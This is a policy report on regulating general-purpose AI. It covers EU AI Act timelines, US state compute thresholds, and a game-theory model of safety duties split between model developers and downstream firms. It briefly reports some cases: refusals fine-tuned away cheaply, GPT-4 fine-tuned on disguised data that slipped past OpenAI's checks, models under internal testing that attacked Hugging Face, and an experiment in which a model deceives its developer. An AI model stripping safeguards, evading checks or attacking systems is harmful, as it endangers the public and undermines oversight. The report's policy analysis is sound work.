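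| Company | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation, information for the vendor, copyright policy and data summary (Article 53) | When it releases the model in March 2026 |
| Model developer | Notifying the Commission, testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents and security (Articles 52 and 55) | Within two weeks of foreseeing that it will cross 10^25 FLOP for the notice; the other duties follow the model's life |
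| Vendor | Telling applicants that they are talking to AI, if the tool includes a chatbot (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Vendor | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Following the vendor's instructions, putting a competent person in charge, keeping logs, and informing staff and applicants | 2 December 2027 |

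The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market at that time have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The vendor and the employer might avoid the high-risk duties altogether. Cooley explains that a company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards without new obligations, as long as its design stays materially unchanged. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major changes. This could be harmful for a hiring tool, because fixing bias may require a redesign that would end the exemption.

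If the developer releases its model only outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU, but the vendor sells its tool there anyway, the European Commission will treat the vendor as the model's provider. The vendor would then owe the duties for a 4×10^25 FLOP model that it did not train and may not understand. A small company therefore needs to check the model's licence as well as its own fine-tuning compute.

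In other respects the one-third rule suits companies that adapt models. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses modify existing models and that small changes should not bring all the obligations of a model provider. But compute is a poor measure of a modification's effects. Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals for less than $200, which would buy far less than a third of the compute Meta used to train the model. The Commission reasons that a developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones. The developer of an open-weight model would then have to consider in its risk assessment that someone will fine-tune away the refusals.

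### The 2026 omnibus

The Act's original timetable would have made the model rules and most of the high-risk rules enforceable on the same day, 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028.

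The main reason was a lack of technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements, such as adequate accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to work out how a company can meet them. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

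The omnibus left the model rules and most transparency duties on schedule, so the model rules are being enforced first, even though the law began as a list of regulated uses. The Commission can fine the developer in the example for failing to give the vendor proper documentation, but until December 2027 no authority can use the Act's high-risk rules against the vendor if the tool works badly. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on discrimination and data protection law, or on other EU rules such as those on product liability.

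The omnibus also changed who supervises applications. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now alone supervises most applications whose provider also made the underlying model. Cooley notes that this also applies when the model and application come from different companies in the same corporate group, though national authorities keep the lead in areas such as policing and finance. The AI Office would supervise ChatGPT and the models behind it. A national authority would supervise the independent vendor's hiring tool, and would need the AI Office's help to learn about the model.

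### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its main powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce risks and require it to withdraw a model from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with at most $1 million under California's SB 53.

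The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. He found the Office much more demanding than in the previous year, when it had mostly cooperated informally. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblower reports and complaints from downstream developers. The vendor in the example could use the last of these if the model's documentation was inadequate.

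More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests, according to Borak (2026) of the news service MLex. The questions concerned safety, security and training. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that they covered copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The requests show that the Commission is using its powers, but they are not yet evidence that it can make a developer change a model.

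The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported in June 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that will evaluate models. The unit has only a few dozen developers to supervise, but each investigation may require it to test a model whose developer has far more specialists and computers.

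Supervising applications requires many more authorities than supervising models, and governments have been slow to set them up. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The extra time before the high-risk rules begin may therefore help governments as much as companies.

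### Criticisms of the two tiers

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's application-level rules demand too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving the EU more time. The omnibus did remove most of the Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery, which has its own safety law, and it simplified paperwork for more medium-sized companies. For a vendor of hiring software, though, Raposo seems largely right. White & Case also concludes that the extension does not materially reduce the work companies must do.

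The delay also invites the opposite complaint, that people affected by these systems must wait another 16 months for protection. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone a conformity assessment, because a vendor can't easily show that its tool is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But an employer doesn't need a technical standard to meet its duty to tell applicants that it uses the tool, so the EU could have kept that duty on the original timetable.

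Critics of the model tier disagree about which risks it should cover. While experts were drafting the Code, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that developers must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy as well as safety, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes them. The final Code requires developers to consider such risks, but it requires a full assessment in every case only for the four dangers it lists. One defence of this choice is that discrimination in hiring or lending is easier to detect in an application, where the high-risk rules will deal with it, but the postponement of those rules weakens this defence.

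The most serious gap concerns unreleased models. Zhang Ying (2026), writing in *Internet Law Review*, points out that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that the other duties depend on a company putting a model on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing internal tests. Zhang concludes that the legislators were thinking of finished products, and that companies can therefore argue the duties do not apply during development.

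The European Commission answers part of this criticism in its guidelines. It treats a model's life as starting with its main training run and expects developers to manage systemic risks from then on, including before release. This reading probably covers the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month. It is much less convincing for the research prototype. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so it might never become a general-purpose model under the Act. The guidelines' rule on internal use would cover the prototype only if it had been essential to a service for outsiders or had affected people's rights in the EU.

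The reporting duty has a similar weakness. The Commission says that serious incidents include major cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code gives signatories five days to report one after they learn of the model's involvement. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. Even so, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to Yicai. A shorter deadline would have helped little, because OpenAI took eleven days to discover that its models were responsible. The EU could do more by applying the duties to contain and monitor a model from the start of training, whether or not the developer intends to release it.

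## How do laws decide which models or developers are covered?

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute as the first test of whom to cover. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26. A developer can calculate training compute before anyone has used the model, but it has become a weaker guide to what the model can do. Legislators could instead test a model's abilities or consider the size of the company that trains it, but both alternatives also have problems.

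### Six operations per weight per token

For a language model, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights (also called parameters) by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. It takes about four more to work out how the weights should change. According to *Scaling Laws as Governance Clocks*, OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is:

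6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about one three-hundredth of California's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

Estimates of training compute have to be adjusted for newer models. Many activate only some of their weights for each token, and only the active weights count toward the estimate. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates a large amount of text for the developer to score, and the developer has to add the compute used to generate it.

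Training compute appealed to lawmakers for practical reasons. A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so it can estimate the compute and notify a regulator before there is a model to test. Two people with the same records should calculate roughly the same figure, even if they disagree about what makes a model dangerous. A high threshold also exempts nearly every company, because few can afford so many chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities.

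*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a modest case for compute as a first filter. It proposes that crossing the threshold should trigger a notice to the regulator, followed by tests and risk assessments that determine which safeguards the developer needs. It also says that regulators should update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes. Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is aimed at laws that set a number and neither update nor supplement it.

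### What a sixfold yearly gain does to a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about six each year. If that rate holds, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below even the EU's threshold.

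The rate is uncertain. A 2024 study involving some of the same researchers found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that slower pace, the two-year figure would be 1.25 × 10^25. Both rates are averages over many tasks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

As chips improve and companies buy more of them, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing efficient models that can do what only the largest could do before. Raising it would exclude the models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it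 would also miss more of the efficient ones.

Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That would bring in a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, and developers usually keep such figures secret. The threshold would also miss models with older dangerous capabilities that have become cheap to develop.

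### Most Claude models fell below 10^26

The best evidence that the compute threshold now misses some frontier models comes from a developer. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Many used considerably fewer, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

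backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic later confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning. So the company did not get under the line by leaving out part of the training. The word "most" does leave room for its largest models, perhaps Fable and Mythos, to have used more. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, in which case a larger share of their models may be over the threshold.

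One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under SB 53, so having mostly smaller models doesn't exempt Anthropic. But the duties to publish a report at release and to report safety incidents apply only to models above the threshold, so a covered company could release a highly capable model below it without having to do either.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and said that relying on this threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. His claim is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's training figures. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

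David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associates with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He wrote earlier that a bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast partly supports him, because it implies that 10^25 will soon be an ordinary amount of compute. But his comparison with leading models looks weak after Kaplan's disclosure, because some frontier models used less than a tenth of the compute he attributes to them. A law could also spare start-ups by adding a test of revenue or spending.

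Lowering the threshold would solve the problem only briefly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it will fall tenfold in about 15 months.

### Reasoning models, small models and groups of models

A compute threshold also relies on a model's abilities being fixed by the end of training. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a different kind of model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It performed better when it had more time to do so.

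Training-compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much. The added reasoning may give the user a much better answer, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

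Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between training compute and ability. Kaplan's post compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. This loss normally falls as developers use more pretraining compute. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal loss, and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

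Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that this shift caused the acceleration, but it is consistent with the figures for individual models.

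Developers can also train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its answers to train a small model with 30 billion weights. Training the small model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the large model has a trillion active weights and generated a trillion of those tokens, generating them adds about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the 10^25 threshold, even though the small model benefits from a training run 30 times that threshold.

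The EU's method of counting would give the same total, because it leaves out the large model's own training. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This test works only if the regulator knows which model the developer distilled.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers increasingly run many models together. A system of a hundred small models might be more dangerous than one large model, but a compute threshold applies to each model separately. They imagine a developer with a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Neither would be especially worrying on its own, but the agent could get that information from the weaker model, and no measurement of either model alone would reveal this risk.

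Training compute is also getting harder to add up. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of a model's compute, up from about 1% when lawmakers first proposed thresholds. Lawmakers also have to decide whether a failed run that restarts from a saved copy counts twice, how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, and whether to cover a more efficient successor designed by a covered model. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold has reason to prefer whichever answer exempts it. The EU has settled several of these points in guidance, so they are manageable, but someone has to keep the guidance up to date.

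### Loss and capability as triggers

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The plan was voluntary, but a legislature could use loss to decide which models a law covers, in the same way as compute. One clear advantage of loss is that it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture.

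Kaplan supports shared measurements but sees problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test, and each company measures loss with its own code, so the figures are not directly comparable. Kaplan would use several measures together, including a model's overall abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

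A law could define the models it covers by their dangerous abilities rather than their training compute. For example, it could apply to any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. This would cover dangerous models that needed little compute because they were distilled or trained efficiently, and leave out huge models that are harmless.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that such a law would reward developers for not knowing their models' risks. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One spends months testing for biological risks, finds them and comes under the law. The other runs no such tests, so it can say that it knows of no reason why the law should apply. Governments and the public still learn much of what they know about dangerous abilities from developers, so discouraging these tests would deprive them of information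 they especially need.

Timing is also a problem because some dangerous properties may appear during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure and may not have settled. Experts also disagree about which results should cause alarm. For example, an experiment in which a model deceives its developer may or may not predict how it will behave elsewhere. Naming a particular test in the statute would make the rule clearer, but Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between models within years or even months. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out a trigger for models that clearly show a very dangerous ability, but they would draft it cautiously.

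A government could reduce developers' incentive to avoid capability tests by requiring the tests or running them itself. It would then need another way to choose whose models to test, since it can't test every model on the internet. A capability trigger is therefore more useful as a second step, after the law has used a rough measure such as compute or company size to set who must test. The law could then base the developer's further obligations on the test results.

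### A billion dollars of research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage first by company. Their sample statute covers anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work to train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of making them able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The models must also be meant to adapt or reason at least about as well as a typical person. They offer this wording as an illustration and say a legislature could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute.

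Some writers compare AI with finance and medicine. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and its maker rarely does anything after shipping it that makes it more dangerous. It regulates many banks as institutions, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A hosted model resembles a financial product, because the host can change its safeguards or security at any time. The comparison fits open-weight models less well, because better procedures at the developer don't make the copies people already have any safer.

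A spending test has practical advantages. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models, and a legislator without technical training can follow it. A high enough threshold exempts small firms and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of companies. A spending test also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. If a developer must publish safety information with each new model, a lawyer has to decide whether a retrained version, or an old model with better tools, is new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and sooner if it made a decision likely to increase them substantially.

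The sample wording leaves some problems of definition. "Typical human cognition" is a vague standard for reasoning, and a company's accountants would have to separate covered research from ordinary product work done by the same staff on the same chips. These problems matter only for companies close to the $1 billion threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be covered on any sensible reading.

A small developer with a dangerous model is a more serious problem for a company-based law. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million in rented computing, not counting earlier research. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, more companies will be able to match today's frontier abilities on budgets far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based law could then miss important risks,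 but reply that the largest developers would still create risks and need supervision. If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier had the dangerous ability, a second company-based law might cover them. They admit that they have no very good answer if the ability spreads widely. They think restrictions on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour heavy spending on defences for critical infrastructure.

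Spending and compute thresholds are hard to enforce against foreign developers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, where an American regulator cannot inspect its accounts to see whether it spent more than $1 billion, or its training records to see how much compute it used. A capability test works better here because anyone can download the model and test it, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

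Companies might also split themselves up to keep each part below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, since American law already treats related companies as one for some purposes in banking, labour and bankruptcy cases. With so few firms at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would also be fairly obvious. State legislators have also guarded against such splits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, even indirectly.

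A revenue threshold can miss developers that a spending threshold would cover. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product to sell. A company like that could spend more than $1 billion on research while earning almost no revenue. California's heavier duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to it, even if it trained the world's largest model.

### SB 1047 and its veto

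Critics of SB 1047's compute threshold pointed out that falling costs would bring ordinary models under the bill, and Senator Scott Wiener, its sponsor, accepted an amendment that also required a training cost above $100 million. This was only a partial remedy, because it would have exempted every model that cost less to train, including any that had become dangerous.

The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer breached these duties and harm followed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that developers would have had to build in a "kill switch", test their models for safety and undergo audits.

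Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

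The objection about small models supports a wider trigger, while the objection about basic functions supports regulating uses. Newsom's point about small models looks stronger after distillation and Kaplan's disclosure than it did in 2024. Yet Wiener's next bill, which Newsom signed a year later, still had the 10^26 threshold.

### Three states with almost the same trigger

SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires of covered companies. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 followed that advice by dropping SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for critical harms, and relying on disclosure instead. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that companies must also set up confidential channels for employees to raise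 safety concerns, and may not retaliate against those who do.

New York began with a stronger bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on training. It would have required them to publish a safety protocol and, according to LawAI, to have "appropriate" safeguards against an unreasonable risk that their models would cause a disaster, defined as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the act would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks.

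Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the remaining differences between the two states' laws were minor but meaningful. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. New York has also created an office to oversee developers and make rules, and large developers must keep the state informed about who owns them.

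Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes a significant step further than the other two laws, because a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The law gives private citizens no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so only the state can enforce it.

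| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, testing, shutdown ability, audits, reasonable care | 72 hours | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Release and incident reports, whistleblower protection; safety framework for large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | January 2026 |
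| RAISE Act, New York | Almost the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus ownership filings and an oversight office | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Almost the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus ownership filings and a yearly independent audit | 72 hours | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while California's maximum is $1 million.

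Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states were deliberately building a coordinated set of laws, with shared definitions and a new layer from each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws have in effect created a national standard, because the large developers operate in all three states. This spares companies the conflicting rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. But a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three laws, however capable it is. The Illinois auditors won't change this, because they check compliance with the law, and its main duties don't apply to such a model.

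### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within seven months, the attack on Hugging Face, the kind of event its drafters had in mind, showed how narrowly the law defines a reportable incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was now asking the state to toughen it. OpenAI may have several motives, including a wish to see its rivals bound by the same rules, but its request still counts against the argument that disclosure duties were too heavy for the industry to bear.

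The most detailed assessment so far is Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53. They regard the law as a critical first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. They want California to get fuller information about serious incidents, improve its ability to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also think the question of which companies to cover is not yet settled. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

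There is little public evidence yet that the law has made any model safer. Companies confidentially send the state their incident reports and assessments of internal risks, and the emergency office's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Kaplan's figures, which help show whether the trigger works, came from a voluntary blog post.

California's procedure for revising the trigger is slow. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. If that took a year, developers could by then use about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match a model that needs 10^26 today, based on the sixfold estimate.

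## How should duties be split between a model's developer and those who build on it?

A model's developer and the companies that build on the model can each prevent some harms that the other cannot, or could prevent only at much greater cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For general-purpose AI, this principle often leads to shared duties. Lawmakers also have to consider how each company will react to the other's duties, because a developer may do less if the law requires more of its customers.

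### Who can prevent a harm most cheaply

Suppose a model sometimes repeats private addresses from its training data. The developer could fix this by retraining the model for $1 million, or each company building on it could filter out addresses for $10,000. With 20 products, the filters cost $200,000 in total and are cheaper than retraining. With 1,000 products, they cost $10 million, and the developer should do the work. The two costs are equal at 100 products, so the cheaper option can change as more products use the model.

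Preventing a harm can also block harmless uses. A developer could stop its model from ranking job applicants unfairly by making it refuse every request about a CV, but careful employers would then lose a useful tool. The vendor of a hiring tool can test it for bias and correct it without affecting anyone else's product.

For some harms, a model's developer and the company that builds on it can take different precautions. The developer of the model behind a companion chatbot can train it to respond well when a user mentions self-harm. The app's maker can check users' ages, decide which characters to offer and interrupt very long sessions. A duty on only one of them would leave out a precaution the other could take at little cost.

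A developer and a company building on its model could, in principle, divide the work by contract and pay whichever of them can do it for less. But the person who might be injured is not a party to that contract, and a small vendor can rarely change a large developer's terms. The stronger company may use the contract to pass on liability for harms that the weaker one cannot prevent.

### Two firms and a safety floor

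*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies how a model's developer and a downstream firm that builds on it would respond to regulation. In its mathematical model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the downstream firm or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer decides how much safety to build in, and the downstream firm decides how much to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

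In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, and a firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Let x be the safety that the developer builds in and y the safety of the finished product. If the firms share revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their profits are:

Developer: y/2 − x²

Downstream firm: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it would earn. Each adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.50 and each firm earns 0.1875.

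Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to bring the product's safety to 0.49, which is below its current level. The developer knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.49 even if the developer builds in no safety. The downstream firm would then earn 0.245 and spend 0.49², or about 0.240, so it would still make a tiny profit and would not walk away. The developer would earn 0.245 at no cost, which is more than its earlier profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the finished product's safety falls to 0.49.

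The loss can be larger. With these numbers, any downstream floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than with no rule, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would earn more by investing as before.

| Floor | Safety added by developer | Safety added downstream | Total safety | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
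|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream only, 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Downstream only, 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer only, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.50, finished product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the developer alone raises safety to 0.75, but the developer pays for the improvement while the downstream firm shares the extra revenue. If the regulator set this floor above about 0.68, the developer would lose money and withdraw. With floors on both firms, total safety reaches 1.00 and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this result by agreement, because their promises to each other would not be credible without the law. Once the developer had invested 0.50, the downstream firm would earn more by adding only 0.25.

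A strict floor on the downstream firm alone also produces a safety level of 1.00. But the developer then contributes just enough to keep that firm in business and takes all the profit, so even a small extra cost, such as an audit, would drive it out of the market. The model therefore shows that rules on applications can make products less safe when the rules are weak, not that they generally do.

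Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms in a game of this type share the revenue, some weak downstream floor backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety. They again found backfiring when the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the downstream firm. In an example with three downstream firms, a floor on those firms alone made two of the three products less safe.

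These results are theoretical, with no data on how real developers respond to regulation. They also assume that customers pay more for safer products. Customers may plausibly pay more for a more accurate medical chatbot, but they are much less likely to pay more for a model that is less useful to hackers, because the hackers' victims are not the model's customers. If customers wouldn't pay more for safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, and a minimum safety standard for the downstream firm could not make matters worse.

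The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and strictly enforce the floor, and that the downstream firm can always pay to add more safety. In practice, a vendor may be unable to remove a hidden flaw however much it spends. Finally, the model assumes that the downstream firm can never make the product less safe than the AI model it received, although real downstream developers can.

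### How downstream changes raise risk

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines this possibility for companies and individuals who modify a model, whether by fine-tuning it or by adding tools and scaffolding, but not for those who use it unchanged. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when the paper was written, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

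A downstream developer can raise risk, even unintentionally, by weakening a model's safeguards or improving its abilities. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models more likely to answer dangerous requests. In another experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, disguising the training data so that it passed the company's checks.

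A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues examined ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine or having it choose the best of several answers. Most of these techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A vendor can therefore make a model much more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

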